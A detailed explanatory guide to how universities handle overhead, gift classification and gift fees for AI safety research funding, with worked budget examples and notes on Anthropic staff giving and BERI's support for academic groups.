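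This was harder in 2012, when MIT set aside about $11 million a year for these gaps and turned a project down if neither that money nor the professor's own unrestricted funds could cover the shortfall. In 2023 MIT announced a significant increase in central funding and gave departments and laboratories their own allocations, so that professors no longer had to ask several offices (Barnhart, Shor and Zuber 2023, *Changes to under-recovery administration*). MIT also covers the whole gap centrally for a few programmes, including some Simons Foundation awards for postdoctoral researchers (MIT, *Sponsor-Specific Under-recovery Guidance*).

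Harvard's arts and sciences faculty and its engineering school set a minimum rate instead. Under a pilot policy described in Harvard's *Indirect Costs*, foundation awards since November 2025 must include overhead of at least 15% on everything except capital equipment. The theory group would owe $60,000 in overhead, $20,000 more than Coefficient Giving would pay. That gap is far smaller than at MIT, but Harvard will accept the grant only if there is a plan to cover it.

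The professor can fill the gap by charging shared costs or part of their academic-year salary to the grant. Charging salary is convenient for the university, but the funder then pays for time that Harvard would otherwise have covered. The professor can also use discretionary money, such as a start-up account. A waiver is the last resort, and reviewers look at how much discretionary money the professor has and how often they have asked for waivers before.

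Under Harvard's *FAS Indirect Cost (IDC) Shortfall Recovery Process*, waivers of more than $50,000 go to the dean's office. A 10% cap is five percentage points below the 15% minimum, so a grant with about $1 million of direct costs reaches that threshold if the professor has no other way to fill the gap. If the funder commits the whole award at the start, the Faculty of Arts and Sciences takes the full shortfall from the professor's discretionary account at the end of the first financial year, even if the project runs for three years.

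Harvard exempts student support, fellowships and some early-career awards. An early-career award qualifies only if the funder's call is specifically for early-career researchers and the professor is untenured and within ten years of their PhD. A general AI safety grant to a young professor would not qualify.

### Oxford, Cambridge and full economic costing

British universities estimate a project's full economic cost instead of adding a federally negotiated percentage to its direct costs. University of Strathclyde's *Full Economic Costing (fEC)* lists the components as all staff time (including the professor's), other direct costs such as travel and equipment, a charge for buildings, and indirect costs. The government's research councils then pay an agreed share of the total, which Oxford Brookes' *Transparent Approach to Costing* gives as 80%. (Oxford Brookes is separate from the University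 of Oxford.) *Understanding low levels of FEC cost recovery on UKRI grants* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2025) examines why universities recover a low share of their costs on these grants.

Charities often pay less overhead by design. The Healthcare Infection Society, a medical charity, pays for salaries, consumables, travel and equipment but not for buildings, administration or staff shared across several projects. The public bodies that fund universities contribute separately to those costs. For English universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, this money comes through the Charity Research Support Fund.

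Suppose a project at Oxford has a full economic cost of £500,000, including £300,000 in direct costs that such a charity would cover: research staff, travel and computing. A research council would pay £400,000 and the charity £300,000. Coefficient Giving would pay £330,000, which is the direct costs plus 10%. The university would then have to find the other £170,000, and it should not assume that the support fund will contribute to an American foundation's grant. The professor should ask the research office whether it will before the university prices the bid.

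### Signs of trouble

A professor who asks for a waiver after finishing the budget may be too late. UC Santa Cruz asks for campus waiver requests at least two weeks before the proposal goes out. CU Boulder's *Indirect Cost (F&A) Waivers and Reductions* (2018) requires them at least ten business days before the funder's deadline. UC campuses are not supposed to open an account at a reduced rate without an approved exception, so a forgotten waiver can leave a group with an award it can't spend. UC also won't approve an exception after the project ends to cover an overspend or costs the funder has refused.

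A budget line that reads "overhead, 10%" without stating the base is another warning sign. According to UC's manual, many small foundations do not state the base clearly, and they often mean a share of the total award. At MIT, a difference in base can itself create a shortfall, so the department head needs to know the base before agreeing to cover it.

Departments can also stop a grant by declining to sign. Boston University's *Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Reductions or Waivers, Guidelines on* requires signatures from the professor, the department head and the dean before a waiver request goes to the provost's office. At MIT, a department head who has to cover $158,400 has reason to hesitate. The professor should talk to the department head before telling the funder that the project can go ahead.

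Approval may not last, either. A UC exception covers one funding period at one campus, so a joint project between Berkeley and UCLA needs two approvals, and a renewal needs new ones. Governors State University normally waives overhead on a seed grant only if all later funding for the project carries the full rate. A group that accepted this condition could not renew the project with a funder that pays 10% overhead.

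## Deciding whether the money is a gift or a sponsored award

A professor needs a waiver only if the university treats the money as a sponsored award, so the funder and the professor may both prefer to call it a gift. But the university decides which it is, based on the terms of the payment.

### How universities define the two categories

The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) requires a gift to come from charitable intent. Money is a sponsored award if the university agrees to complete a set of activities in exchange for it, even if the funder receives no product. Most sponsored awards pay for research, but they can also pay for teaching or public service projects.

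Funding for alignment research often falls between a gift and a sponsored award. A foundation that pays a professor to study how AI models deceive their overseers usually wants no product or profit, but it does want the research done, and it may have chosen the professor because of a particular plan. The classification can depend on whether the professor has promised to carry out the plan or has only described it.

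Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (1979, last revised in November 2022) allows a donor to receive a proposal before making a gift, on the understanding that the proposal does not commit the university to a specific line of inquiry. A sponsored project normally starts from a detailed statement of work that the university commits to.

Besides the statement of work, Stanford looks at financial accountability and deliverables. Financial accountability means conditions such as a line-item budget, regular financial reports, audits and the return of unspent money. An agreement can count as sponsored without containing all of them. Deliverables are things the funder gets or controls at the end, including equipment, data, technical reports and rights in inventions.

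Stanford also has a category for fellowships, which may suit a funder that wants to support a particular postdoc. If the funder names the postdoc, Stanford normally treats the money as student aid and charges no indirect costs. If Stanford chooses the postdoc and the money supports research training, the payment is a sponsored award.

### Terms that always make a sponsored award

The UC policy considers much the same terms as Stanford's, but it separates those that decide the classification on their own from those that only count towards it. Staff first check for three features, any one of which makes the money a sponsored award.

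The simplest is that the money comes from the US federal government. A National Science Foundation grant is never a gift.

Under the UC rule, a payment is also a sponsored award if the work involves testing or evaluating proprietary material, including software, that the funder provides. For example, an AI developer might give a university group access to an unreleased model and pay the group to look for dangerous behaviour. That payment would be a sponsored award even if the developer called it a donation and asked for no report. This criterion would not apply if the same developer supported the group's work on other companies' openly available models.

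The remaining feature is that the funder receives rights in the university's intellectual property, or directs how the university manages or publishes its results. Licences, options and rights in data count. Permission to use the university's name when acknowledging a gift does not count, nor does a clause requiring the university to follow its own intellectual property policy.

The University of California counts a requirement to release results as open source towards treating the money as a sponsored award, because the funder is then controlling what the university does with its own work. This could surprise a safety funder, since open release gives the funder no private advantage and many funders would see it as a charitable request.

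The rule could matter, for example, in the joint call on multi-agent safety that Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and others issued in 2026. The call offers up to $10 million, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), and some of that money comes from Google.org. Under Google.org's terms, set out in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions*, recipients must license any code under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence within three months of writing it and may not file patents on the work.

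Applicants can decline Google.org's terms and remain eligible for money from the other funders. A Berkeley professor who accepts the terms and receives Google.org money has a sponsored award, whatever the rest of the letter contains. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences typically makes its awards as gifts and does not seek ownership of intellectual property. A professor who declines Google.org's terms might therefore still receive a gift, and the group could still choose to release its code.

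The British government's contract for the Alignment Project is an even clearer case. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the AI Security Institute, has published its standard agreement. Under it, the university owns the results but gives the government a free, irrevocable, worldwide licence to use, publish and sell them. At UC, that licence alone would make the money a sponsored award.

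The agreement's other terms also fit a sponsored award. DSIT pays in instalments tied to deliverables and expects monthly reports. It can change the scope of the work or the size of the grant with reasonable written notice, but the university may not change the work. DSIT can also demand unspent money back within 30 days, audit the grant for up to seven years after it ends, and terminate it with 30 working days' notice. Other funders that contribute to the Alignment Project may use different terms.

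### Weighing the remaining terms

If the money has none of the three decisive features, UC staff weigh what the policy calls general indicators. The following terms suggest a sponsored award:

- a precise scope of work set by the funder
- a detailed technical report or line-by-line accounts
- a fixed period for the work
- the return of unspent money
- money from a state, local or foreign government

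Charitable intent, irrevocable payment and the absence of any substantial return suggest a gift. So does money for an endowment or a building.

Staff classify the money as a gift or a sponsored award based on the balance of indicators. The University of California provides an optional checklist but expects staff to use judgement as well as count ticks. When the fundraising and sponsored projects offices are unsure, they work out an answer together, and the head of the campus or a designee makes the final decision.

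Besides the award letter, staff must consider the funder's call for proposals, the professor's request and any correspondence about the same work. A short, friendly letter may not be enough to make the money a gift if the call for proposals was full of milestones.

According to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Schmidt Sciences makes gifts by a simple letter, whereas a grant requires both sides to sign an agreement with clauses on matters such as intellectual property and indemnity. It prefers gifts because they usually involve less administration, but it will discuss a grant if a gift turns out to be no easier for the university.

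Schmidt Sciences funds multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts, and each later gift depends on progress towards the goals in the proposal. UC's checklist lists payments that depend on progress as a sign of a sponsored award. Reviewers for the joint 2026 call also judge whether a proposal's milestones and deliverables are well defined. A campus could reasonably accept a one-year letter as a gift if it contains no other conditions, but the funder's preference for gifts does not determine whether the money is one.

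OpenAI's past Superalignment grants, which were generally gifts in university terms, raise a similar question. In its *Indirect costs / overhead policy*, OpenAI asked for a brief email each quarter and a write-up at the end, and it paid some multi-year grants annually after a light review of progress. The emails would not have stopped UC from treating a grant as a gift. But OpenAI also expected grantees to make their results public, and UC would have had to decide whether this amounted to directing how the university published its work.

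The Cooperative AI Foundation avoids some of this uncertainty by telling universities that it pays them through grants, "as opposed to unconditional gifts". A professor who applies can therefore plan for a sponsored award from the start.

### Terms that settle less than people expect

The University of California does not consider whether a funder will pay indirect costs when it decides if money is a gift or a sponsored award. A foundation that pays nothing towards overhead can therefore still be making a sponsored award, and the professor then needs the university to accept the lower rate, just as with a 10% cap.

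The word "grant" is no more reliable, because private foundations use it for almost all their charitable payments, including many that UC would classify as gifts. Companies sometimes call a payment a gift even though they require deliverables.

Progress reports cause the most confusion. UC's 1980 policy listed factors to consider but did not identify which were decisive. By the time the university replaced it in 2022, donors commonly asked for progress reports, and the new policy allows a gift to come with a summary of the work and spending. A technical report with detailed results, however, counts towards classifying the money as a sponsored award.

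Some guidance is stricter. *Contract Accord 11* (2019), from UIDP, an association of universities and companies, lists required progress reports among the conditions that conflict with a gift. UIDP wrote it for corporate money, where a report may have commercial value, so it is weaker evidence of how a university would treat a foundation's money.

UC also disregards several clauses that make a letter look like a contract. These include indemnities, the choice of governing law, the funder's right to audit spending, and the requirement to use the money for its stated purpose.

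Jaan Tallinn, an AI safety funder and the main donor in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, pays some of his grants through the company Survival and Flourishing .Com. *Grant Funding Award*, the company's template letter for these payments, calls the money a grant throughout. The recipient must use it for a stated purpose, indemnify Tallinn and the company, and accept California law. The template also has a blank space for listing any reports the company wants.

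The template has no end date, budget or provision for returning unspent money. At UC, nothing in it would count towards a sponsored award unless the company filled in the blank with a demand for detailed reports. The payment would probably be a gift if the stated purpose were "research on AI alignment", but the university would have more reason to call it sponsored if the purpose were a list of experiments.

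UC can treat money as a gift even if the donor's pledge was not legally binding. A donor may sign such a pledge when planning to give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants, because the rules on these funds restrict binding pledges. A gift is normally irrevocable, and the money meets that condition once UC receives it.

### Where universities disagree

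Universities can reach different decisions about the same letter. The table compares UC's treatment of some common terms with the rules at four other universities. Those rules come from Stanford University's *Determining Whether Funding is a Gift or Sponsored Project*, a 2016 checklist; the University of Kansas' *Gift or sponsored project determinations*; the University of Utah's *Funding Determination*; and the University of Louisville's *Sponsored Project or Gift Designation*.

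| Term | University of California | Other universities |
|---|---|---|
| Money from a foreign government | Suggests a sponsored award | Always sponsored at Stanford and Utah |
| Fixed period | Suggests a sponsored award | Fits either category at Kansas |
| Funder approves budget changes | Suggests a sponsored award | Fits either category at Kansas |
| Funder may audit spending | Irrelevant | Suggests a sponsored award at Utah; needs research office review at Kansas |
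| Indemnity for the funder | Irrelevant | Suggests a sponsored award at Utah; needs research office advice at Stanford |
| Funder pays overhead | Irrelevant | Always sponsored at Louisville |

The last row matters for AI safety money. If Schmidt Sciences sent a plain letter offering $100,000 for alignment research, with $10,000 of it allowed for overhead, UC could accept the money as a gift. The University of Louisville would have to treat it as a sponsored award, because it automatically classifies money that pays indirect costs that way. Neither university treats an award as a gift just because the funder refuses to pay overhead.

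The University of Kansas is less strict about some conditions that UC treats as warning signs. Its table shows a fixed period and advance approval of changes as compatible with both gifts and sponsored awards, as is the return of unspent money, at least where the funder reimburses costs. However, Kansas sends any award that involves a financial audit or a subgrant to its research office for review.

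Kansas also requires a review when the research needs approval from an ethics board, and the University of Utah treats such oversight as a sign that the money is a sponsored award. A theory group would rarely need that approval, but a group that tests whether a chatbot can manipulate volunteers would. A university could therefore be more likely to classify the theory group's money as a gift, even if the funder sent both groups identical letters.

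An earlier classification may not carry over when a professor moves to another university or shares a project with a colleague elsewhere, so the research office needs to see the actual letter.

### Two letters from one foundation

Suppose a foundation wants to give a Berkeley professor $400,000 for alignment research and drafts two letters. Under the first, the milestone letter, the foundation pays for a two-year programme of experiments and keeps close control. Under the second, the support letter, it backs the professor's research in general and asks for a short summary each year. In both cases the money is not federal, and the foundation provides no software to test and takes no rights in the results, so UC would turn to the general indicators.

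| Item on UC's checklist | Milestone letter | Support letter |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Five specified experiments | "Research on AI alignment" |
| People | Foundation must approve any replacement for the professor | Professor decides |
| Budget | Line by line | General, one page |
| Budget changes | Large changes need approval | No approval needed |
| Period | 24 months | None stated |
| Later payments | Second $200,000 depends on milestones | None; full payment at the start |
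| Unspent money | Goes back to the foundation | Stays with the university |
| Financial report | Line by line | Total spent |
| Research report | Technical results for each milestone | One-page yearly summary |
| Equipment and records | No terms | No terms |

The milestone letter has nine signs of a sponsored award. Its only sign of a gift is that the foundation makes no claim on equipment or records, so the university will classify the money as a sponsored award. Stanford would too, because the letter includes a detailed statement of work and requires strict financial accountability.

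All ten terms of the support letter suggest a gift. Naming the professor doesn't change this, because UC's checklist allows a donor to let a named individual choose who does the work. The yearly summary is ordinary reporting to a donor. The money would still be a gift if the foundation added the sentence "this grant may not be used for overhead".

### Changing the terms

The foundation might look at these results and ask the professor to call the milestone letter a gift, but the University of California forbids employees to mischaracterise money to avoid indirect costs or gift fees. UIDP similarly advises companies that a gift is not an appropriate way to avoid overhead that would otherwise apply. It also warns them that some professors may encourage gifts because it leaves them freer to spend the money.

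The foundation can, however, change what it asks for. Stanford University lets its staff adjust an agreement's terms, in consultation with the funder, when the funder clearly intends a gift but the wording suggests a sponsored project. The new wording must reflect the real arrangement. If the foundation deletes the milestones from the letter but then emails the professor to say that the second payment still depends on them, only the paperwork has changed, and UC would have to take the email into account.

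Suppose the foundation first loosens its control over the money. It pays the full $400,000 irrevocably at the start, which removes both the conditional second payment and the return of unspent money. It also accepts a general budget and stops approving changes to it. UC's checklist would then be tied, with five signs of a gift and five of a sponsored award.

The foundation could move the money clearly onto the gift side by replacing the five experiments with a broader purpose, such as research on how AI systems deceive their overseers, and accepting general summaries of progress and spending. The tally would then be eight to two in favour of a gift. The foundation could probably keep its two-year period and its say over who replaces the professor, but dropping both would be safer.

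These changes reduce the foundation's control over how the money is used. Suppose that after a year the professor has abandoned three of the experiments and begun a different project on deception. Under the milestone letter, the foundation could withhold $200,000. Under the revised letter, the foundation has already paid and cannot get the money back, because the professor is still working within the stated purpose.

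Stanford University's *Other Support Conditions of Gift Letter* (2025), a template for donors, sets out the control a donor gives up. Any proposal the donor has seen is "descriptive, rather than prescriptive", and the donor must give the university considerable latitude in spending the money. Stanford keeps all the data and intellectual property. The donor has no influence over the content or results of the research and cannot issue a press release about the gift without Stanford's written consent.

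The template also replaces any earlier understanding between the two sides, written or oral, so a foundation that signs it cannot later rely on a spoken promise from the professor. If the programme closes before the money runs out, a university official named in the letter by position, such as the department chair, directs the remainder to similar work.

The stated purpose still protects the donor. Stanford does not accept restricted gifts that it cannot use as the donor intends. If circumstances change, it needs the donor's approval for a new purpose, or a court's approval if it cannot reach the donor. A donor who writes "research on AI alignment" can therefore object if the department spends the money on computer graphics, but not if the professor switches from one alignment problem to another.

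A foundation loses little by giving up the milestones if it mainly trusts the professor's judgement. But if it needs those five experiments, perhaps because another group's work depends on them, a sponsored award with a waiver is the better choice.

The foundation can regain some control by making smaller gifts. It could give $200,000 now, with no promise of more, and decide a year later whether to give again, which would limit its risk to one year's money at a time. But if it says now that the second gift depends on the first year's results, the arrangement comes close to the conditional payments that UC treats as a sign of a sponsored award.

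Yearly gifts also make it harder to hire. A professor with one year of money may be unable to offer a postdoc a two-year contract, and some universities must have the full salary before they can advertise the post. Schmidt Sciences will consider paying several years of a postdoc's funding upfront if the university can show that it has such a requirement.

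## What a gift costs and what it allows

A university doesn't charge its negotiated overhead rate on a gift, but it may charge a gift fee. At Berkeley, the fee on a research gift is slightly higher than grant overhead capped at 10% of direct costs.

### Berkeley's two fees

UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006) sets a 5% fee on ordinary gifts to help pay for fundraising, and a 10.5% fee on research gifts. A research gift is irrevocable, has no deliverables, and supports either a research programme or the work of one or more named faculty members. The support letter in the previous section, for "research on AI alignment" in one professor's group, fits that description.

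Of Berkeley's 10.5% gift fee, 7.5 percentage points go to the unit that administers the gift (usually the professor's department or research centre), 2 go to central research offices, and 1 goes to future research, such as seed projects. On a $400,000 gift, the fee is $42,000 and the unit's share is $30,000. Berkeley expects the unit to spend its share on administering that gift, so the professor can reasonably ask what help with hiring or purchasing the $30,000 will buy.

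Berkeley takes the fee once, when it transfers the gift to the unit. The fee is the same whatever the group later buys, so it also applies to money spent on tuition and servers, which are exempt from the negotiated rate.

A donor who mainly wants to support students may pay less. Berkeley appears to treat gifts for fellowships as ordinary gifts, so $400,000 for graduate fellowships in computer science would carry a $20,000 fee. If the donor tied the fellowships to one professor's project, the campus might well apply the higher fee.

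Berkeley last revised this policy in July 2021 and set the next review for June 2025. The 2021 version still appears to be current, and the UC Berkeley Foundation's *Giving & Payout Policies* still lists the policy in 2026. A donor should still confirm the figures, because Berkeley planned to reconsider the fee on ordinary gifts before its next fundraising campaign. It last changed that fee in 2016, doubling it from 2.5% to 5%.

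### The fee compared with a 10% cap

Berkeley's fee is 10.5% of the whole gift, while Coefficient Giving's 10% limit is a percentage of direct costs. Dividing the fee by the money left for research gives an effective overhead of 0.105 / 0.895, or 11.7% of direct costs. The same conversion applies to a limit on overhead's share of the total award.

A $1 million research gift therefore leaves $895,000 for the group. A $1 million grant with overhead at 10% of direct costs leaves $909,091, or about $14,100 more. Under Schmidt Sciences' limit of 10% of the total award, the grant would leave $900,000, only $5,000 more than the gift.

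The Berkeley theory group needs $400,000 for direct costs. A donor would have to give $446,927 to cover them, while Coefficient Giving could do so with a $440,000 grant. A funder whose cap Berkeley already accepts therefore saves no money by making a gift, although it may still want the group to have the extra freedom a gift allows.

Donors without an accepted cap on overhead can save a lot by making a gift. If Berkeley charged such a donor its full 60.5% rate, the same budget would require an award of $593,600, $146,673 more than the gift.

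A funder with a 10% cap might or might not allow the 10.5% fee. Berkeley's policy does not mention funders' caps, and none of the overhead limits described earlier clearly covers gift fees. A funder could decide that its cap applies only to overhead in a grant budget. Or it could count the fee as an indirect cost because it pays for shared administration. The fee would then exceed the cap, since it equals 11.7% of the money left for the project, and on a $440,000 gift it would be $6,200 too high. The department might agree to return that amount to the project from its $33,000 share, but the professor should settle this with the funder before the money arrives.

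Donors can also object to the fee. According to the University of California's *Development Reference Guide* (2025), the university's lawyers consider a one-time fee on most restricted gifts consistent with trust law, unless the donor objects or the gift's terms prohibit it. If the donor and the campus can't agree, the campus must waive the fee or reject the gift. For ordinary gifts, a dean who wants the gift can forgo the school's half of the 5% and pay the chancellor's half from other funds. Berkeley's policy describes no such arrangement for research gifts.

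### Stanford, Harvard and Brandeis

Stanford adds an 8% infrastructure charge to each expense as the group spends the gift. A $1 million gift therefore pays for $925,926 of research, compared with $920,000 if Stanford deducted 8% at the start. Stanford's *Rates* (2021) lists 8% for every financial year from 2006 to 2025. Stanford's *Burdening*, updated in May 2026, confirms that the charge still applies but does not give the percentage.

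A donor can't avoid the charge just by refusing to pay it. Under Stanford's *Infrastructure Charges*, the provost and the chief financial officer must both approve any exception. The department can ask to pay the charge from another account, but if the two officers refuse, Stanford must decline the gift. Stanford exempts donated capital equipment but charges for equipment a group buys with gift money. A company that gave a group $100,000 of servers instead of the cash to buy them would save the group $8,000.

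Students paid from a gift can cost more at Stanford in other ways. Stanford (2026) announced that from the 2026–27 academic year it will cover 75% of research assistants' tuition on eligible grants, up from 55%. The eligible grants appear to be those that pay the full overhead rate. If so, a gift or a capped grant would have to cover more of the tuition. Stanford also charges a health insurance supplement on research assistants' pay from gifts, but not on their pay from sponsored awards.

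Harvard's arts and sciences faculty and its engineering school charge at least 15% on gifts that they can spend in full. The rule comes from the *FAS and SEAS Policy on Assessments and Indirect Costs*, the pilot policy that also sets a 15% minimum for foundation grants. Both schools collect the charge as the recipient group spends the gift, and they normally refuse gifts that prohibit the charge.

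Harvard's 15% minimum charge on gifts excludes direct student support, while its 15% minimum on grants excludes capital equipment. A theory group with $400,000 of direct costs, including $80,000 of tuition, would pay at most $48,000 on a gift and $60,000 on a grant. An experimental group with the same direct costs, including $80,000 of tuition and $100,000 of servers, would pay at most $48,000 on a gift and $45,000 on a grant. Which charge is lower can therefore depend on how much of the money goes to student support and how much to equipment.

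Some universities charge more. Brandeis' *Gift Overhead Assessment* sets the charge at 20% but exempts capital projects and financial aid that reduces tuition. The table shows how much of a $1 million gift would remain after each university's charge if none of the spending were exempt.

| Money | Charge | When the university takes it | Left for research | Effective overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
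| Berkeley, ordinary gift | 5% | On receipt | $950,000 | 5.3% |
| Stanford gift | 8% | As the group spends | $925,926 | 8.0% |
| Grant capped at 10% of direct costs | 10% | As the group spends | $909,091 | 10.0% |
| Berkeley, research gift | 10.5% | On transfer to the unit | $895,000 | 11.7% |
| Harvard gift (arts and sciences, engineering) | 15% | As the group spends | $869,565 | 15.0% |
| Brandeis gift | 20% | As the group spends | $833,333 | 20.0% |

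Stanford is the only one of the four where a research gift costs less than a grant with a 10% cap.

### What the researcher can do with a gift

Professors often value gifts for their flexibility. Colorado State University Pueblo's *Guidance on distinguishing gift vs grants in external funding* notes that a gift generally has no time limit. Suppose a professor has $100,000 of a gift left when a postdoc's fellowship ends. The professor can pay the postdoc until the next grant starts, or keep the money for a year and wait for the right PhD student. Under a two-year grant that requires the return of unspent money, the group could lose part of its award if hiring is slow.

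Researchers funded by a gift can change direction within its purpose, which is useful in AI safety because a new model can make a planned experiment pointless within months.

Gifts also require less accounting. The University of North Carolina Wilmington, for example, does not require formal financial accounting to the donor, according to its *09.100 Organization and Administration of Fund Raising*.

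A gift for a professor's research is still not the professor's own money. The University of California guide warns that a gift "for Dr. Smith in his absolute discretion" might not be tax-deductible, because tax officials could see it as a private benefit to him. To avoid this, the gift documents should limit the money to research expenses and require a department chair, dean or similar official to approve the spending.

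Gifts still involve some paperwork. California requires professors to disclose their economic interests when a private donor earmarks money for their research, unless the donor is exempt. The University of California also gives extra review to gifts of $50,000 or more that relate to emerging technology and come from a source associated with a "country of concern".

### What happens if the researcher moves

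A professor who moves to another university may not be able to take the unspent part of a gift. The University of California advises its campuses to keep the money and spend it on similar research. A donor who gave $400,000 because of one person's ideas could therefore end up supporting a colleague who works on a related problem.

The University of Illinois is more flexible. Its *11.4 Relinquishing Gifts to an External Institution* lets a departing employee ask the university to transfer the unspent balance of a gift, though the university doesn't have to agree. The donor must have restricted the gift solely to that employee's scholarly work. The unit head and the university's foundation must both approve, and the new university must confirm in writing that the researcher has started work there and that it will honour the donor's restrictions. Equipment bought with the gift can move under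 similar conditions.

A gift for "alignment research in the computer science department" would fail the first of these conditions even if everyone knew which professor the donor had in mind. A donor who wants the professor to be able to take the money to another university should name the professor's research in the gift letter. That would not help at CSU Pueblo, which does not allow unspent gifts to be transferred to another institution.

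A transfer may also cost money. Berkeley charges its fee at the start, and its policy doesn't provide for a partial refund if the professor leaves early. The new university may then charge its own fee on the amount transferred.

### What the donor gives up

A donor who wants a tax deduction has to give up real control over the money. At the University of California, a donor can sit on an advisory board as long as the university makes its own decisions. The university advises against letting donors choose or veto which faculty members or research awards receive the money. A safety foundation with technical staff could therefore advise on a gift-funded grant programme at Berkeley but should not choose the recipients.

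Universities decide whether to refund a gift. CSU Pueblo does not let donors take gifts back. UNC Wilmington can return a gift if it was sent there by mistake or if the university can't follow the donor's wishes. Returns for any other reason require a separate review. University of California chancellors can return gifts when necessary, but this does not entitle a dissatisfied donor to a refund.

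If the University of California ignores a gift's stated purpose, the state attorney general can enforce that purpose on the public's behalf.

Under California law, a gift is revocable unless the donor specifies otherwise, so the university prefers a letter that calls the gift irrevocable. Gifts of community property, which a married couple owns jointly, need the consent of both spouses, and a spouse who has not agreed can revoke their own share. For large gifts, the university tries to get both spouses' signatures.

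### Donor-advised funds

Someone who uses a donor-advised fund gives cash or shares to a public charity, known as the sponsoring organisation, and normally takes the tax deduction at that time. The sponsoring organisation then owns the assets, so the donor can recommend a payment to a university but can't compel it.

Donor-advised funds pay charities because the donor has already received a deduction for a charitable gift. Paying a person could turn that gift into a private benefit, and federal law taxes sponsoring organisations on grants to individuals. A donor can therefore recommend a gift to Berkeley for a professor's alignment research, but can't use the fund to pay the professor or an independent researcher directly. Berkeley charges its 10.5% fee on all research gifts, including those made through these funds.

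Pledges are harder to arrange because only the legal owner of the money can promise it. If a donor signs a binding three-year pledge and the fund then pays it, the fund may have settled the donor's personal debt, which could count as an improper benefit. In 2017 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) indicated that it might allow such payments if the sponsoring organisation did not mention the pledge, the donor received no other significant benefit, and the donor did not claim a second deduction. By July 2025 it had not issued a regulation to that effect. The IRS is stricter with private foundations. If a foundation pays its founder's binding personal pledge, the IRS treats the payment as self-dealing and taxes the foundation.

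The University of California therefore asks donors who plan to use these funds to sign a non-binding "gift intention". For large gifts, the university likes to include a statement that it is relying on the money, but that wording could make the promise legally enforceable.

A gift intention is a weak basis for hiring. The university can't record it as money owed and may have no claim to the remaining payments if the donor dies or loses interest. A professor who wants to offer a postdoc a three-year contract should ask the donor to recommend the full amount at the start.

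### Gifts from AI companies

Companies can gain the most from making gifts, because the University of California and Stanford rarely reduce overhead on sponsored awards from companies. On the Berkeley theory group's budget, a research gift would save an AI company the full $146,673 calculated above, but the company would have to give up deliverables and any rights in the results.

Such gifts are common enough that Stanford University has standard letters for simple, one-time gifts from companies. Little information is public about how much unrestricted money AI companies give to alignment academics. OpenAI's past Superalignment grants are the clearest example, although they came with the reporting and publication conditions described earlier.

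### Giving by AI company staff in 2026

Employees may soon give far more than the companies do. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Other employees have committed shares that could be worth billions, and the company has promised to match them (Fortune, January 2026). The match is reported to be up to three to one (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

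These sums are uncertain. The founders can revoke their pledge, and the value of every gift of shares depends on the stock price. Shares that an employee has already put into a donor-advised fund are a firmer commitment, since the sponsoring organisation owns them and must use them for charity, but no particular university has a claim on them.

There is not yet good public evidence of how much of this money has gone through donor-advised funds or reached university groups. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names safety nonprofits, political campaigns and global health charities as likely recipients, but does not discuss donor-advised funds or academic laboratories. Transformer also expects some employees to give through advisers such as Coefficient Giving, its main funder, which invites donors who plan to give more than $250,000 a year.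 If their money reached Berkeley as a Coefficient Giving grant, the 10% cap would presumably apply, while an employee's direct gift to a professor's research there would incur the 10.5% fee.

Professors who evaluate Anthropic's models also have to decide whether to accept money from its staff. A gift letter gives the donor no say over results, but a professor who hopes for another gift may still hesitate to publish unfavorable findings. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the publication Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies.

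Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so most of the money could not arrive immediately. A professor who has only an employee's promise should not yet make job offers for the coming academic year.

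## Paying a nonprofit to support a university group

Even a flexible gift becomes the university's money, so a professor has to spend it through the university's hiring and purchasing offices. A donor can bypass those offices by paying a nonprofit that buys things or hires people for the group. The university then receives no cash on which to charge overhead or a gift fee.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is the best-known charity of this kind in AI safety. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017 to help people who work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. BERI is independent of UC Berkeley and supports groups at many universities.

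### How a collaboration works

A research group or an individual academic applies to BERI, which has invited applications in rounds. In its 2023 call, BERI offered new collaborators free services that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". Its examples were equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel, and experts hired to support the research.

Once BERI accepts a group, the group's members can ask for help as needs come up. For example, if a PhD student needs an illustrator for a paper, BERI can find one, sign the contract and pay the bill. In BERI's early days, its executive director vetted each task for its likely impact and for whether someone else could do it.

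Two jobs that BERI did in 2017 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley show why a group might want this. CHAI arranged its first workshop at short notice and outside working hours, when university staff were not available, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer while the center tried to hire its own through the university. The developer took over the website from a student and often made changes the day they were requested.

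BERI can pay for a collaboration from its general funds. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $70,000 so that BERI could take on more university groups in 2024. A funder can also give BERI money for one named group, and that money in effect becomes the group's budget. BERI told Open Philanthropy in 2017 that it would move money freely between roles within such a budget. A professor whose sponsored award has a line-by-line budget might need the funder's approval to do the same.

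"Free" means that the group doesn't pay, but donors still have to cover the cost of BERI's staff. It is unclear how BERI now divides that cost between general donations and grants for particular groups. On its 2026 home page, BERI advertises financial management, HR, grant administration and compliance support for university collaborations and for projects it sponsors by serving as their legal home. The page lists no fee and does not repeat the earlier promise of free services. A funder planning a large grant for one lab would need to ask BERI what it will deduct.

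### The grant of July 2017

Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records a grant of $403,890 in July 2017 for BERI's work with CHAI. BERI was then five months old, with a volunteer executive director, two part-time staff, a few contractors and about $50,000.

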